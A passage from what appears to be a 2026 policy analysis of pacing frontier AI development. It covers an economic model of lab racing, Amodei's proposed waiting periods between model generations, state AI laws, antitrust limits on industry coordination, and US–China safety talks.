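A fivefold increase in the safety share therefore removes less than a third of the danger. The labs undo part of the benefit, because safer progress gives them less reason to hold back. Gan shows this in a second calculation that makes safety research 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

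The 53.6 percent is probably too high even for this grim scenario. The labs put a quarter of their computing power into safety and the rest into capability research, leaving none to serve customers. In the model they lose nothing by this, but a real company needs the revenue.

Gan also doesn't model how well the audits work. If an auditor's finding led a board to stop a training run, the accord would slow that company down. But the accord has no penalty for a board that does nothing. It also doesn't require companies to publish the results, and customers can reward a good audit only if they see it.

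Besides a common limit, Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow the labs, in which they all publish every capability discovery immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take the full danger of its own research into account. In the model, they slow to the pace that the best common rule would set. Companies seem very unlikely to agree to this, and foreign developers would get the discoveries too.

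### Proposals to slow down

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had called on the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request, made in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), went further than audits.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On 30 November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considers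 a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The most specific proposal is the speed limit, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

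If the period of fastest progress included four such models, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 8 to 12 months, and waits of 14 days to less than two months. The real delay would probably be shorter than these totals, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent even if every lab is delayed by 12 months.

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay would only slightly lower a lab's chance of winning the prize, from 33 to 31 percent if it had two equal rivals. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

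### Regulatory capture or a common interest

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, responded favourably to the September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The more detailed November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Endorsing a slowdown in general commits an executive to much less than accepting a particular law.

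Axios reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry obtaining rules that serve its own interests. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks had responded to the September essay by telling the leading companies to go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission.

It is reasonable to suspect that rules meant to bind every competitor would favour the leading companies. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a rule that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. Compliance costs also tend to hurt small firms most, as they did under the GDPR. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

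But Sacks's advice to go ahead alone doesn't account for why a company might want a law. In Gan's model, a drastic limit on research lowers a lab's value by about a fifth if the lab acts alone, but more than triples that value if the limit binds all three labs, mainly because they are more likely to survive. A company could therefore want a common rule out of both self-interest and sincere concern, without taking anything from customers or new competitors, so its request for a law doesn't prove either capture or sincerity.

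The details of a law would reveal more about a company's motives. A company seeking protection from competitors would favour licences that are expensive for newcomers and cheap for itself, while one worried about catastrophe would accept a limit on the most capable models, even though that would bind it first and let followers catch up. Amodei's waiting period is closer to such a limit, because it applies to new frontier models. Much would depend on who decides which models count, and an agency that relied on Anthropic's staff to decide would be easy to capture.

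Amodei also believes good practices can spread without a law. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Recruiting pressure could plausibly spread the use of outside evaluators or published risk reports. It is less likely to spread long delays, which hurt a rival more than losing a few recruits, and Amodei wants legislation for those.

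### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that bind large developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. New York uses the same revenue threshold. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue is therefore exempt from the main duties, even if its model is dangerous. As training methods improve, developers can also reach the same capability with fewer operations, so equally capable models can fall below a threshold based on computing power.

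California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

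None of these duties requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The New York fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

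California's law could still make a promise to wait more credible, because a company that ignores its published framework breaks the law. But the company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons, so Anthropic's old promise to pause would have been legally binding only until the next revision. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws, and in June it proposed a federal framework that would codify them (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and their leaders want an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute,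 notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a speed limit on AI development would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

### Competition law

Companies could try to agree on a limit among themselves, but American competition law might forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who jointly delay better products look a lot like a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Citing public safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

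Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they test each other's models or share accident reports, each still decides for itself what to develop and sell. An agreement to pause development when a model passes a danger threshold limits that freedom, so it carries more legal risk. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what cooperation on safety the law allows. Later that year, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

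Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that regular meetings among the accord's signatories may raise antitrust concerns, and a president's signature doesn't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act. Under an existing law, courts must weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

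Congress could remove the legal risk. Saunders reports that by September it had already written an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted. But permission to cooperate might not be enough. In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement to slow down fails because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to a binding speed limit. Companies may lobby together for legislation, and obeying a federal limit would not be a conspiracy.

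### Rivals abroad and the talks with China

An American law would do little to slow laboratories in China. Saunders reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned about China when he opposed a moratorium in September. If Chinese developers didn't wait too, a single 90-day delay could use up nearly the whole American lead, which is 93 days by Raschka's comparison. Amodei proposes protecting the lead with controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement on safety. These aims are in tension because the two governments disagree over the controls.

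The US and Chinese governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026, *Before the first AI crisis*) report that a September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to go further.

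The talks continued anyway. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to the same site's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

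Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety. That broader agreement is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition the same day to global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

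The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, BigGo Finance reports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over export controls as unresolved, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new curbs could strain relations.

The talks have therefore moved since October towards warnings and shared testing methods, but not towards a limit on speed. The incident channel might help a little with pacing, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model pacing can depend on how quickly rivals notice cheating. But a warning about an accident reveals little about how fast a laboratory is advancing, and a government that was secretly racing would have reason to keep quiet. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what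 would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
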